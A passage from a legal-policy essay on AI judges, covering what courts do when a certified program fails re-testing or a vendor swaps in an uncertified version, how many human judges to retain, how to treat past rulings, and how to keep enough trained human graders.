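If a new version caused the failure, the quickest replacement is the last version that passed. That won't work if the law has changed and the old version now fails too. A rival certified program, which Volokh suggests keeping as a backstop, is better protection, but programs from different companies may run on the same supplier's model and share its faults. The certificate should name the model's supplier so that a court can choose a backstop that uses a different supplier's model.

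Human judges are the last resort when an AI judge is suspended, and a court that has let them go can't get them back quickly. At the Los Angeles workload of about 2,000 cases a year per judge, a court with 20,000 cases a year would need ten judges. If it had kept two, a four-month suspension would leave it about 5,300 cases behind. A legislature that adopts an AI judge should therefore decide in advance how many human judges to keep, or which retired judges would return. The court could also let its remaining judges use the suspended program to prepare drafts, but the judges would be under great pressure to sign them.

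Rulings already made are harder to deal with. A failed re-test shows that the program persuades the panel too rarely, but not that any particular ruling was wrong. Reopening every ruling would also hurt people who won fairly and have since spent the money or moved house. A longer deadline for appeal is probably enough for rulings that a certified version made before it failed, as long as a human judge hears the appeal. Volokh himself asks what use it would be to have much the same program review its own decision.

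The overnight swap is different, because the version that ruled never had a certificate. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) is a rough human precedent. The US Supreme Court held that an official who had heard a case for the Securities and Exchange Commission did not have a valid appointment. Because Lucia had objected in time, the Court gave him a new hearing before a different official, without asking whether the first decision was right. Litigants who lost to an uncertified version have a similar claim to a new hearing.

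If the court waited for the people affected to object, it would mostly help those with lawyers. It could instead run the certified version on every affected file and have a human judge rehear the cases that come out differently. If 9 percent of the 1,700 rulings did, that would mean about 150 hearings. Some of those differences would be due to chance, and some of the new model's rulings would be better. A tenant whose flat the landlord has already let to someone else may get only money. The vendor should pay for the hearings and the compensation, which would give it a reason to announce changes beforehand.

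### Who will be left to mark

All of this depends on people who can tell a good opinion from a bad one. Volokh worries in two footnotes that such people may become scarce. If AI replaces the junior lawyers in law firms, he writes, the human lawyers will have retired or died some decades later, and there may be nobody to give the machines' work a legal edit. Relying on AI judges may likewise leave far fewer people who know the law. He still expects some scholars and activists to understand the legal system well enough to serve as evaluators.

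Kahan and colleagues found cultural bias in law students, which casts doubt on that reassurance. If resistance to such bias comes from years of practice, people who have only read about judging may not have it. The shortage would also affect more than the panel, because working judges have to serve as contestants in the Henry Test and replace a suspended program.

A court could meet all three needs by sending a random share of its cases to human judges who work without AI drafts. Their opinions would supply the comparisons for the next test at little extra cost, and the judges would stay in practice. In Los Angeles, 5 percent of the docket would be about 60,000 cases a year, enough work for 30 judges. But if judges serve for 20 years, only one or two of the 30 would retire each year. If they then graded tests for 15 years, there would be about 22 retired judges available at a time, too few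 for even one test under the thirty-grader design. Courts would have to share their retired judges or assign a larger proportion of cases to humans.

The litigants in those cases might object that they got a slower judge, or a worse one if the programs keep improving. The court could let them choose the program instead, but then the remaining cases would no longer be a random sample.

Courts could also train graders. New graders could mark old opinions whose faults experienced panels have already identified, and see after each one what they missed. The central fund could pay lawyers to sit as temporary judges for a few months every few years, so that they decide real disputes as well as read about them. This training has to start while there are still experienced judges to teach it, before a court has any trouble finding graders.
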